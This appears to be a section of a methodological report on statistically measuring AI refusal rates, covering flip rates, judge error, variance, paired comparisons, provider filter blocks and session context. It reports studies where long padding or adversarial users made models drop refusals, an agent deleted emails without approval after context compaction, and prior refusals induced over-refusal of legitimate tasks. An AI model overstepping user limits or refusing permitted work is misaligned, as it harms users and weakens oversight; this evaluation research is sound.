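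In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), a provider filter blocked 44% of requests to Claude Fable 5.1 that contained forty digits separated by spaces. It blocked none when the same digits had no spaces. In four re-checks that November, the filter blocked nothing. A change to the filter could explain this, but the cause is unknown.

Judge errors also add variation, and over many attempts even rare errors can make a consistent model look unstable. If a judge mislabels 1% of responses at random, a prompt that the model refuses every time has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of getting at least one wrong label in 20 attempts.

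### Flip rates in four open models

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model got every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a seed is the starting number for the random draws). Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial help or compliance.

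The flip rate is the share of prompts whose label changes at least once across repeated attempts. Larsen also calculates a stability index for each prompt:

stability index = (attempts with the most common label) / (all attempts)

A prompt that always gets the same label scores 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8, which means fewer than 16 of its 20 attempts get the same label.

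| Model | Flip rate, all 20 attempts | Flip rate at temperature 0 (5 attempts) | Flip rate at temperature 1.0 (5 attempts) | Mean stability index (20 attempts) | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 0.965 | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 0.944 | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 0.938 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 0.938 | 12.0% |

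The overall flip rates of 18–28% are higher than those at any single temperature partly because they cover more attempts, which give a label more chances to change. A prompt with a 95% refusal probability has a 23% chance of flipping in five attempts and a 64% chance in 20. Reports of a flip rate should therefore include the number of attempts. The stability index tends to be higher with fewer attempts, since a few attempts can agree by luck. With two possible labels, a prompt that is refused half the time scores 0.69 on average over five attempts and 0.59 over 20.

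Stability depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword. The 112 requests for copyrighted text had a mean stability index of 0.568, and 89.3% were unstable. The 118 hacking requests had a mean of 0.862, and 22% were unstable. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. These figures appear to be for Llama 3.1 8B, with its responses labelled by a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B. Under that judge's labels, about 125 prompts were unstable in total. If so, most of the unstable prompts were copyright requests, and the same model would look much steadier on a benchmark without such requests.

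Some of the flips come from the three-way labels. The average flip rate for the four models falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

Other flips come from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same response to all five attempts for 154 prompts, yet the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. So at least 9 of the model's 81 flips at that temperature were judge errors. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would have caused about 51 of the 81. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels for only 1 of the 643 prompts with five identical responses. Larsen left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made it less consistent. An evaluator can keep this inconsistency from looking like a change in the model by labelling each distinct response to a prompt once and reusing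 the label for exact copies, though this won't correct wrong labels.

### How often one attempt gives the usual label

Larsen also checked how often one attempt, or the majority label of several, matches the majority label of the full set. These figures are for Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama 70B judge:

| Attempts per prompt | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All temperatures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
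| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

With pooled temperatures, agreement reached 96.3% with five attempts and 97.8% with ten. For agreement above 97%, Larsen recommends one attempt at temperature zero, three at low temperature, five at 0.7 or 1.0, and ten when pooling temperatures.

The advice for higher temperatures is weaker than it looks because it relies on comparisons with a full set of only five attempts at each temperature. Five attempts necessarily agree with that set completely, and three attempts make up more than half of it. With a larger set, the agreement figures would probably be lower and the recommended numbers of attempts higher.

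Larsen's figures also cover only how often the label for an individual prompt is right, which is useful for someone who wants a list of refused prompts. Most evaluators want an overall refusal rate, and for that they should average the attempts instead of taking a majority vote. In the 100-prompt example, a majority vote over five attempts still has a 50% chance of labelling each uncertain prompt a refusal, so the overall rate varies as much as it would with one attempt. A majority vote can also bias the result. If the model refused the 20 uncertain prompts 60% of the time, the true rate would be 82%, but a majority vote over many attempts would count all 20 as refusals and give 90%.

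### Repeated runs on frontier models

Larsen's results don't establish how stable the leading commercial models are. The four models tested have at most 12 billion parameters, and Larsen ran them without a system prompt or provider filter and cut their responses off at 512 tokens. Larger models may be steadier because they recognise more requests clearly, or less steady because they reason at length before deciding.

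Jordan's tests from August 2026 are closer to what customers use because the models ran at their providers' default settings with the filters on. Of the refused prompts that Jordan re-sent four times, 1.9% to 15.0% got both a refusal and an answer, depending on the model. These percentages aren't flip rates because they leave out every prompt that a model answered the first time. In the 100-prompt example, a first pass would produce about 80 refusals, 10 of them from uncertain prompts. Four more attempts at each refused prompt would give mixed labels for about 9 of the 80, or 11%, although 20% of the whole set is uncertain.

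Prompts chosen for being unstable also tend to have a different answer rate when retested. Models answered the mixed prompts 42.3% of the time in the attempts Jordan used to select them, but only 23.1% of the time in fresh attempts. Jordan attributes the drop to the selection. A prompt that a model nearly always refuses can enter the group only if the model happens to answer it during selection, and that answer inflates the prompt's apparent answer rate. Researchers studying mixed prompts should choose them with one set of attempts and measure them with another.

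Overall rates can be steady even when single responses aren't. Jordan put 60 opinion questions to nine models, ten times each, in two collections. No model's rate of full answers differed by more than 2.1 points between the two collections. For Opus 5, the rates were 29.3% and 27.2%. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that the refusal patterns of 13 models stayed highly stable when its researchers collected new responses, including to a different sample of 262 prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped between runs at temperature zero, but that the flips nearly cancelled out. An evaluator who needs only the overall rate can therefore tolerate more instability than one who needs to know which prompts a model refuses.

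Repeating a prompt is more informative for some models than others. In Jordan's opinion questions, 23.3% of pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol's final replies under the same conditions matched exactly, compared with less than 0.7% for Anthropic's and Google's models. Jordan thinks this suggests that Sol's default sampling is almost deterministic, although short answers also make exact matches more likely. Agreement across repeats applies only to the setup tested. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Claude Opus 4.1 refused the scoring prompt in all 15 attempts on its website but never refused it through the API.

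None of this gives a flip rate for a frontier model on a complete set of prompts. RefusalBench's design is suitable for measuring one because it makes five attempts per prompt on 19 models.

### Two kinds of variance

Repeating prompts removes only part of the uncertainty in a refusal rate. Miller separates the variance within prompts from the variance between them. The first exists because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The second exists because prompts have different refusal probabilities, so another set of prompts would give another rate. With *n* prompts and *k* attempts at each, the variance of the measured rate *R̂* is

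Var(*R̂*) = (*V* + *W*/*k*) / *n*

*V* is the variance of the refusal probabilities *pᵢ* between prompts. *W* is the average variance within a prompt, which for a yes-or-no label is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). In the 100-prompt example, prompts with a probability of 0 or 1 add nothing to *W*:

*V* = (0.7 × 1² + 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 0²) − 0.8² = 0.75 − 0.64 = 0.11

*W* = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

If the evaluator cares only about these 100 prompts, *V* drops out because the prompts don't change. The standard deviation from run to run is then √(*W*/(*nk*)). With one attempt per prompt, this is √(0.05/100), or 2.2 percentage points. With five, it is √(0.05/500), or 1.0 point.

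If the 100 prompts represent a larger population of similar prompts, the standard error includes *V*. It is √(0.16/100), or 4.0 percentage points, with one attempt per prompt and √(0.12/100), or 3.5 percentage points, with five.

| Attempts per prompt | Standard deviation, same 100 prompts | Standard error, new prompts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 1.6 points | 3.7 points |
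| 5 | 1.0 point | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 3.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.3 points |

Which column to use depends on the claim. A company that sends the same 100 prompts to every new version of a model can use the smaller figure to judge whether the responses to those prompts have changed. A claim about how often a model refuses biology questions needs the larger one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises evaluators who run the same questions several times and report the spread of the totals as the only error. That spread contains no information about *V*. In the example, five passes might give totals of 78%, 81%, 83%, 79% and 80%, and their spread would greatly understate the uncertainty about new prompts.

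The larger figure assumes that the prompts are a random sample from the population of interest. If copyright requests make up a much larger share of a benchmark than of a company's real traffic, the standard error doesn't account for that difference.

### Grouping attempts and related prompts

Five attempts at each of 100 prompts produce 500 labels. Treating them as 500 independent results gives a standard error of √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points, about half the correct 3.5. The 95% confidence interval would then run from 76.5% to 83.5% instead of from about 73% to 87%. Miller warns against such pooling because several answers to the same question aren't independent.

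The remedy is to cluster the errors by prompt. The evaluator first calculates each prompt's own refusal rate, *p̂ᵢ*, and then treats the 100 rates as the data:

SE = √[ Σᵢ (*p̂ᵢ* − *R̂*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ]

This standard error includes both kinds of variance without estimating them separately. On BioSecBench-Refusal, for example, each pair of model and harness was run 321 times, but *n* is at most 107, the number of tasks.

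Related prompts need the same treatment. RefusalBench's 141 prompts come in 47 sets of three, so the sets are the safer unit. If a cluster *c* contains several prompts, Miller's formula reduces to

SE = (1/*n*) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (*p̂ᵢ* − *R̂*) )² ]

The inner sum adds the deviations within a cluster before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. Suppose the 100 prompts were 25 scenarios in four wordings each, and the wording never affected the refusal probability. With five attempts per prompt, the standard error for new scenarios would be √(0.11/25 + 0.05/500), or 6.7 points, instead of 3.5. In one of Miller's real examples, a reading test with several questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error.

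These formulas fail when a model never refuses, because the estimated standard error is then zero. If there are no refusals in five attempts at each of 100 unrelated prompts, a cautious 95% upper limit on the refusal rate for new prompts is about 3%, based on the 100 prompts. Basing the limit on all 500 attempts would give 0.6%, which is too low if refusals are concentrated in a few prompts that the set lacks.

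### Choosing the number of attempts

To estimate a general refusal rate from a fixed number of attempts, it is better to add new prompts than to repeat the same ones. In the example, 500 prompts with one attempt each would give a standard error of 1.8 points, versus 3.5 points for 100 prompts with five attempts each. Jordan's opinion questions show the same pattern. With 60 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten narrowed the margin of error on a change in Opus 5's answer rate from 12.9 to 8.6 points. With ten attempts per question, going from 10 questions to 60 narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7 points.

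Good prompts can be expensive, though, especially if an expert has to write them and confirm that they are legitimate. The standard formula for this kind of two-stage sample gives the best number of attempts as

*k* = √[ (*W*/*V*) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of an attempt) ]

If a new prompt costs 50 times as much as an attempt, the example gives √(0.05/0.11 × 50), or about 5 attempts per prompt. If a prompt costs only twice as much as an attempt, one attempt is enough. Attempts in long agent tasks can be expensive, which favours more tasks and fewer repeats.

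A pilot with at least two attempts per prompt gives rough estimates of *V* and *W*. To estimate *W*, the evaluator averages *p̂ᵢ*(1 − *p̂ᵢ*) over all prompts and multiplies the result by *k*/(*k* − 1), which corrects for the small number of attempts. The evaluator then subtracts *W*/*k* from the variance of the prompts' measured rates to estimate *V*. With only one attempt per prompt, the evaluator can't separate *V* from *W*.

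Evaluators should choose *k* before the main test and use it for every prompt. Repeating only surprising results, or stopping when the rate looks right, biases the rate. Evaluators also have to keep these repeats separate from retries inside the harness, which change the expected rate. In the example, one automatic retry after each refusal would lower it from 80% to 75%.

### Comparing models prompt by prompt

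Repeats are much more useful for comparing models. If two models get the same prompts, the evaluator can average the differences between their refusal rates on each prompt. Much of the variation between prompts cancels out because both models tend to refuse the same prompts.

Suppose model A is the model from the example. Model B is identical except for 10 of the 70 prompts that A always refuses, which B refuses only half the time. B's expected rate is 75%, five points below A's. The difference in refusal probability is 0.5 for 10 prompts and zero for the other 90, so its variance between prompts is 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225. The variance within prompts is 0.05 for A and 0.075 for B, whose 30 uncertain prompts each contribute 0.25. The standard error of the paired difference is

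SE = √[ (0.0225 + (0.05 + 0.075)/*k*) / 100 ]

| Method | One attempt per prompt | Five attempts per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate refusal rates | 5.9 points | 5.0 points |
| Paired differences | 3.8 points | 2.2 points |

Only paired differences with five attempts can distinguish a five-point gap from zero at the usual 95% level, and the interval would be about 0.7 to 9.3 points. Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. The smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 11 points with separate scores, 8 with either pairing or averaging over repeats, and 2 to 4 with both.

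Miller's formula for planning a comparison gives the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference *δ* 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level:

*n* = 7.85 × (*V*_diff + (*W*_A + *W*_B)/*k*) / *δ*²

Here *V*_diff, the variance of the differences between prompts, is 0.0225. To detect a five-point difference with the example's mix of prompts, the evaluator needs about 463 prompts with one attempt each or 150 with five. The second design uses fewer prompts but takes around 750 attempts per model instead of 463. The example's 100 prompts are too few for a reliable test, even with five attempts each.

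Published results often give only each model's total. For one attempt per question, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, √(*R*(1 − *R*)/*n*). This gives 4.0 points for model A, close to the 3.8 in the table. Wang derived the rule from tests of ability, so it's only a rough check for refusals.

To compare more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes a mixed-effects model, a single regression that covers all the models and accounts for related questions. The regression assumes that all questions in a cluster are equally correlated. That assumption may be wrong if the results differ from those obtained with Miller's clustered standard errors.

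### Running the test and publishing the counts

A comparison can still go wrong if the models run at different times. If an evaluator tests model A on Monday and model B on Friday, the effect of a filter update on Wednesday will look like a difference between the models. Interleaving the runs avoids this problem. Each pass should contain one attempt at every prompt with every model, in random order, and the passes should be hours or days apart, which also spreads the attempts over different server loads. The log should record the time of each attempt and the model version that the provider returns.

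The evaluator should then calculate a refusal rate for each pass. Suppose that, after the second of five passes over the example set, the provider changes its filter and starts blocking all 20 uncertain prompts. The expected rate is 80% in the first two passes and 90% in the last three. The average over all five, 86%, matches neither version of the service. A single pass normally varies by about 2.2 points, so a lasting jump of ten points is a clear reason to report the two periods separately. A change that affects only a few prompts is harder to see in the totals but may show up in the records for those prompts.

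Along with the overall rate and its standard error, the evaluator should publish counts for every prompt, as in this invented extract:

| Prompt | Attempts | Model refusals | Provider blocks | Partial help | Full answers | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 017 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 018 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 019 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

With these counts, readers can recalculate the flip rate and both variances, and compare the model with another on the same prompts. If the evaluator also publishes the date and label of each attempt, readers can look for changes over time. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can release the counts under fixed ID numbers and share the prompts only with vetted researchers.

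## Controlling for context that builds up during a session

Averaging repeated attempts works only if every attempt starts from the same context. During a session, the context grows with every step, so a refusal rate measured on isolated prompts may be wrong for step 40. To measure how much the accumulated context affects the refusal rate, an evaluator has to record what the harness adds to the context and vary one part at a time.

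### What the model reads before the request

| Part of the context | Where it comes from | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness or product | Full text and version |
| Tool descriptions | The harness and any connected services | Names, descriptions and order |
| Files and tool results | The task environment | Contents and size in tokens |
| Earlier tasks | The same session, or memory saved from another | Number, order and transcripts |
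| Earlier refusals | The model or the provider's filter | Which turn, who refused, and whether the turn stayed in the context |
| Summaries | Compaction | Text, timing and the model that wrote them |

Tool descriptions can change the refusal rate even if the model never uses a tool. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks with simulated tools. They kept the requests the same and varied the instructions and tools. A system prompt that encouraged tool use, with no tools attached, made little difference. When they added the tools but told the models to answer in words, all eight refused less often, by 6 to 39 percentage points. Telling the models to carry out the request with the tools lowered the rates further. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests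 in plain conversation, 55% with the tools attached and 10% when told to use them.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. A judge model labelled the responses in the conditions without tools, while a script checked for relevant tool calls in the conditions with them. If a model made one such call and then refused to continue, the script could count it as compliant. But the drops are large enough that a refusal rate from a chat test shouldn't be applied to an agent, even one built on the same model.

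### Length and position

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of context length. The test used the easiest version of the AgentHarm tasks, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia and textbook material related to the task category, or descriptions of other tasks.

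With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens, but was lower at 800,000. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% without padding. The paper's abstract puts it at about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the body says it halved, which would leave it at about 40%. The rate clearly fell, but because the two figures conflict, neither is safe to quote.

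Grok's lower refusal rate didn't mean that it did more harmful work. Its score on harmless versions of the tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and its score on the harmful ones also dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000. The share of harmful tasks that a model completes is roughly

completed = (1 − *R*) × *Q*

where *R* is the refusal rate and *Q* is the share of the remaining tasks that the model manages to finish. Suppose a model refuses 80% of tasks and finishes 80% of the rest. It completes 16% of them. If a long context cuts its refusal rate to 40% but leaves it unable to finish anything, it completes none.

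Refusals can also rise because a model has lost track of its task. It may respond that it can't help, and a judge may well label that a refusal. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range of padding, and Hadeliya and colleagues think that something other than safety training may have triggered some of the refusals. Running harmless tasks at the same lengths is a good check. If the model starts refusing those too, or can no longer complete them, the extra refusals are poor evidence of caution.

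Of the other two models, GPT-5 refused at a consistently high rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then much more as the padding approached the model's 128,000-token limit. The log should therefore record the share of the context window in use as well as the number of tokens.

The padding's position matters because old material in a session normally comes before the new request. The refusal rates above come from tests with padding after the task, which is closer to a user giving an instruction and then pasting in a long document. The main comparisons of position and padding type use task scores instead of refusal rates. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast maintained their scores through more padding when it came before the task. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction as padding and lowest with descriptions of other tasks. Some of those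 other tasks were also harmful, so a model might have been refusing the padding.

These tests can't provide a correction factor for current products because they cover four models from 2025, the padding didn't include code or tool logs, and the researchers couldn't separate the models' behaviour from the providers' filters. An evaluator can still use the method by varying the length of the context with the content type fixed, then varying the content or its position with the length fixed.

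### Earlier tasks

Real sessions contain completed tasks, which can affect refusals differently from padding. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave seven open models between 0 and 20 ordinary tool-using tasks, such as checking a balance or reading an email, followed by one of 400 harmful requests. A judge model then assessed from the full trajectory whether the agent had carried out or attempted the harmful action. The "safety rate" is the share of requests for which the agent did neither. It differs from a refusal rate because an agent that fails to act without refusing also counts as safe.

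All seven models were safer after 20 tasks than at the start, by 9 to 52 points. Much of the change can come early. Llama-3.1-8B went from 5.7% to 38.8% after a single task and reached 57.8% after 20. Sun and colleagues also repeated the test with a system prompt that told the agent to put safety first and refuse requests that seemed harmful. Four of the seven models show how differently the two changes can combine:

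| Model | Default prompt, no earlier tasks | Default prompt, 20 earlier tasks | Safety prompt, no earlier tasks | Safety prompt, 20 earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 57.8% | 14.8% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 61.9% | 60.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 67.4% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemma4-26B | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.6% | 94.8% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the safety prompt added 9 points at the start of a session and 30 points after 20 tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B, it added 26 points at the start and 11 after 20 tasks. An evaluator therefore can't find the combined effect of the system prompt and session history by measuring each separately and adding the results.

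The kind of history matters too, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the earlier requests have more influence than the agent's own replies. After real requests and real work, Llama-3.3-70B's safety rate rose from 24% to 62%. It rose from 25% to 86% when they kept the requests but replaced the agent's work with short, agreeable replies, and only from 24% to 26% when they kept the real replies but replaced the requests with random text.

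The invented replies also damaged the agents' ability to work. After 20 of them, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, fell from 78% to 50%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from the history to answer in text instead of calling tools. An agent that has stopped calling tools can't carry out a harmful request either, so part of the higher safety rate may reflect lost ability. After real tasks, the same model's accuracy rose from 79% to 87%, which makes its safety gain in that condition more convincing.

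Harmless requests can also get a different response later in a conversation. In one condition of Jordan's test of nine commercial models, a neutral factual question on the same topic came before each opinion question. This extra exchange lowered the rate of full answers for every model, by 17.8 points overall. For Opus 5, the rate fell from 29.3% to 10.8%. Partial answers and disagreements between the judges counted as failures to answer, so refusals did not account for all of the drop. Jordan had also selected questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts, and responses to such borderline questions probably change more easily than responses to typical prompts.

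Longer harmless conversations don't always have this effect. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) used 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each and found that three models' full-refusal rates were generally similar to, or slightly lower than, those in its shorter test with context, while another model's rate rose sharply. The harness passed on at most four earlier responses, so at turn 20 the model received only those from turns 16 to 19. Two harnesses can send very different amounts of history at the same turn, so the turn number is a poor substitute for the logged context.

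### Past refusals and refusals that give way

To test the effect of past refusals, Sun and colleagues filled the history with harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave the agents legitimate tasks. Over-refusal rose with the number of examples for most models:

| Model | No earlier refusals | 5 earlier refusals | 20 earlier refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
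| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

An evaluator who runs all the harmful prompts before the harmless ones in one session could cause over-refusal in this way. The experiment doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the refusals and how much from the harmful requests that came with them. Repeating it with a history in which the model answered the harmful requests would help separate the two.

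Past refusals affect models differently, so their effect has to be measured for each model. On AgentHarm, Qwen3-30B's safety rate fell from 63% to 22% after 20 refusal examples, although most of the other models became safer. The effect of an earlier refusal also differed between model families in Jordan's tests.

A refusal can also fail to last. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long agent sessions, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues put 13 models through conversations that averaged 14.7 turns. In the adversarial sessions, a simulated user could change its approach in response to the agent's replies. They report how often an agent that had first refused a prohibited action later carried it out:

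post-refusal failure rate = (sessions with a refusal followed by the prohibited action) / (sessions with an initial refusal)

The share of initial refusals that the model later reversed ranged from 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60% for Mistral Large 3. Mistral first refused in 20% of the adversarial sessions and later complied in 12%, which is 60% of its refusals. GPT-4o first refused in 57% and later complied in 15%, about a quarter of its refusals.

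Sol refused at first but later complied in 4% of sessions, yet its overall rate of unsafe outcomes is only 2%. Three other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, have the same discrepancy. Within one set of sessions, the overall rate would include these cases and couldn't be lower, so the two results may come from different runs. The large differences between models are more trustworthy than the exact values for the strongest ones.

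The label for a whole session depends on which moment the evaluator counts. Claude Opus 4.6 refused at first in 76% of the adversarial sessions, but only 67% were ultimately labelled correct refusals. Asif and colleagues checked tool calls and changes to the environment as well as the final response. Labels based on the final response alone were unreliable, agreeing with this full procedure in 71% of cases and missing 18% of the over-refusals. The record of each session should therefore have separate fields for the first refusal, any later action and the final outcome.

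### One block can become many refusals

Provider blocks can carry over from one turn to the next. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to reset the context after its filter refuses a turn, either by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered the block or by clearing the whole history. Otherwise, the refusals continue, probably because the harness resends the conversation with every call and the filter checks the blocked text again.

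Suppose an evaluator asks 50 harmless questions in one session, and only the eleventh triggers the filter. If the harness removes that turn, it records one refusal in 50, or 2%. If it leaves the turn in and every later call fails, it records 40 refusals, or 80%. The result now depends on where the question happened to fall:

| Position of the triggering question | Recorded rate without a reset | Recorded rate with a reset |
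|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 2% |
| 11th | 80% | 2% |
| 50th | 2% | 2% |
| Average over random orders | 51% | 2% |

Randomising the order doesn't solve this problem, as the last row shows. The evaluator has to reset the context or stop the session at the block, and report any unasked questions as missing. If a log already contains a run of blocks, only the first counts as a new block. The rest need a separate label, such as "carried-over block", because nobody knows whether those requests would have been blocked in a clean context.

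A harness can reset a session by removing one turn, which preserves the earlier work, or by clearing the history, which returns the model to something like a first request. The log should record which reset the harness used. Whether the harness then sends the request again is part of its retry policy.

The harness may make a refusal hard to detect. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. Anthropic says the stop reason can look like a normal end of turn, and the field with the refusal details can be empty. A script has to check both fields and treat the turn as refused if either marks a refusal.

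Anthropic's rule covers only blocks by its own filters. A refusal written by the model is ordinary text, and the conversation can continue after it. Other providers' filters may behave differently. An evaluator can test them by sending a plainly harmless question after a block, once with the blocked turn in the history and once without it. If the question fails only when the blocked turn is included, the history is the cause. If it fails both times, the provider may have restricted the account.

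### Rates per call and per task

Even when the harness resets the context correctly, the chance of a block grows with the number of calls, as in the earlier 50-request example. If each call has the same independent chance *q* of a block, the chance for a task with *n* calls is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each call independently has a 0.5% chance of being blocked, at least one block will occur in 4.9% of 10-call tasks (1 − 0.995¹⁰) and 26% of 60-call tasks (1 − 0.995⁶⁰). Two harnesses running the same model behind the same filter could therefore differ by 21 percentage points in the share of tasks blocked, only because one splits the work into more calls. A higher effort setting can also increase the number of calls per task.

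A reader can also convert a rate per task back into a rate per call:

*q* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

Both directions rely on independence, which often fails. Some tasks contain much more of the material that triggers a filter, and consecutive calls share most of their context. A filter that has just passed 50,000 tokens of text will probably pass them again with one more line added. These three invented cases all have an average block rate of 0.5% on the first call:

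| How blocks arise | Tasks blocked, 10 calls | Tasks blocked, 60 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Every call has an independent 0.5% chance | 4.9% | 26.0% |
| 5% of tasks have a 10% chance per call, and the rest have none | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| The first call decides the outcome for the whole task | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the second case, almost all the vulnerable tasks hit a block well before call 60, so extra calls barely raise the rate. The independence formula would overstate the rate for 60-call tasks fivefold. It can also understate the rate, for example if an agent starts with harmless files and reaches exploit code at call 30.

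Evaluators can avoid the assumption by calculating the block rate at each step:

*hₜ* = (tasks with their first block at call *t*) / (tasks that reach call *t* without a block)

If 400 tasks reach call 20 without a block and the filter stops 6 of them there, *h*₂₀ is 1.5%. If *hₜ* jumps at one step, the evaluator can look there for the cause, such as a newly opened file. For tasks of the same length, multiplying (1 − *hₜ*) across all calls gives the share that finish without a block. However, tasks that reach call 60 are a selected group, because the filter has already stopped the ones most likely to trigger it.

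A report should give the refusal rate per task and per call, along with the distribution of calls per task. The rate per task is the one that matters to a customer who wants work finished, while the rate per call helps explain why two harnesses differ. The rate per call should exclude calls made after a block if the context wasn't reset. The report should calculate error bars with the task as the unit.

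### What compaction removes

A long enough session fills the context window, and the harness then compacts the context, by a method that varies between harnesses. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent's harness keeps the task request, the latest screen and the last few steps unchanged, and condenses older history into a summary of goals, constraints, facts, decisions, and completed and failed work. Later compactions update that summary.

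When a session is compacted into a summary, the user's instructions can be lost. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints. The summaries kept about 81% of the constraints, but dropped rules about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. The agent obeyed until the session was compacted, then deleted emails without approval.

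The losses can accumulate over repeated compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that rule violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. In its comparison of methods, the violation rate was 38% when the harness kept only recent turns, 26% when a model wrote a summary, and 0% when the method always kept the oldest turn, which contained the rules. Violations also depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it, although each pairing had at most 15 runs per task. A comparison of agents should therefore use the same summarising model throughout, or treat the summariser as part of each system.

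These studies measure broken rules, not refusal rates. *Governance Decay* notes that refusals learned in training can hide the damage, because a model may still refuse an obviously harmful request after it has lost a rule specific to the session. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found that whether agents overstepped their limits depended on which information survived compaction, not on the amount of context. Losing information could lower or raise the refusal rate. An agent may accept a request it would have declined if a summary drops "don't touch the production server", or decline legitimate work if the summary drops the note that a security test has the owner's permission.

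Compaction can also change the number of blocks. If the summary leaves out the text that triggered a filter, it may end a run of carried-over blocks; if it repeats that text, it may prolong the run. The filter may also block the call that requests the summary. Evaluators can measure the overall effect by saving a session just before compaction, then sending the same test request with the full history and with the summary. They should keep the summary, since its wording may explain any difference.

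### Controls for a session test

The basic control is to run each task in a fresh session, with a new conversation, restored files, empty memory and the same system prompt. Opening a new chat window may not be enough if the harness saves notes between sessions. One simple check is to put a made-up code word in one session and ask for it in the next. If the model gives the word, information is carrying over from the earlier session.

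Tests of accumulated context need repeatable histories. The evaluator can record a session once and replay it to every model before the test request, so that all of them receive the same text. But most of the models are then given a history of work they didn't do, and Sun and colleagues' results with invented replies show how much an artificial history can distort measurements. Complete trajectories with real tool calls are less likely to cause this distortion than short stand-ins. A second version of the test, in which each model builds its own history from the same tasks, shows whether the replay affected the result.

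The environment has to match the replayed conversation. If the agent created a file in that conversation, the file must exist when the test request arrives. *BLINDSPOT* includes a template for tests that branch from a recorded point in a session, with both the conversation and the state of the environment preserved. Its labels distinguish branches that were rerun from those with estimated outcomes, and only the rerun branches give evidence of what the model would have done.

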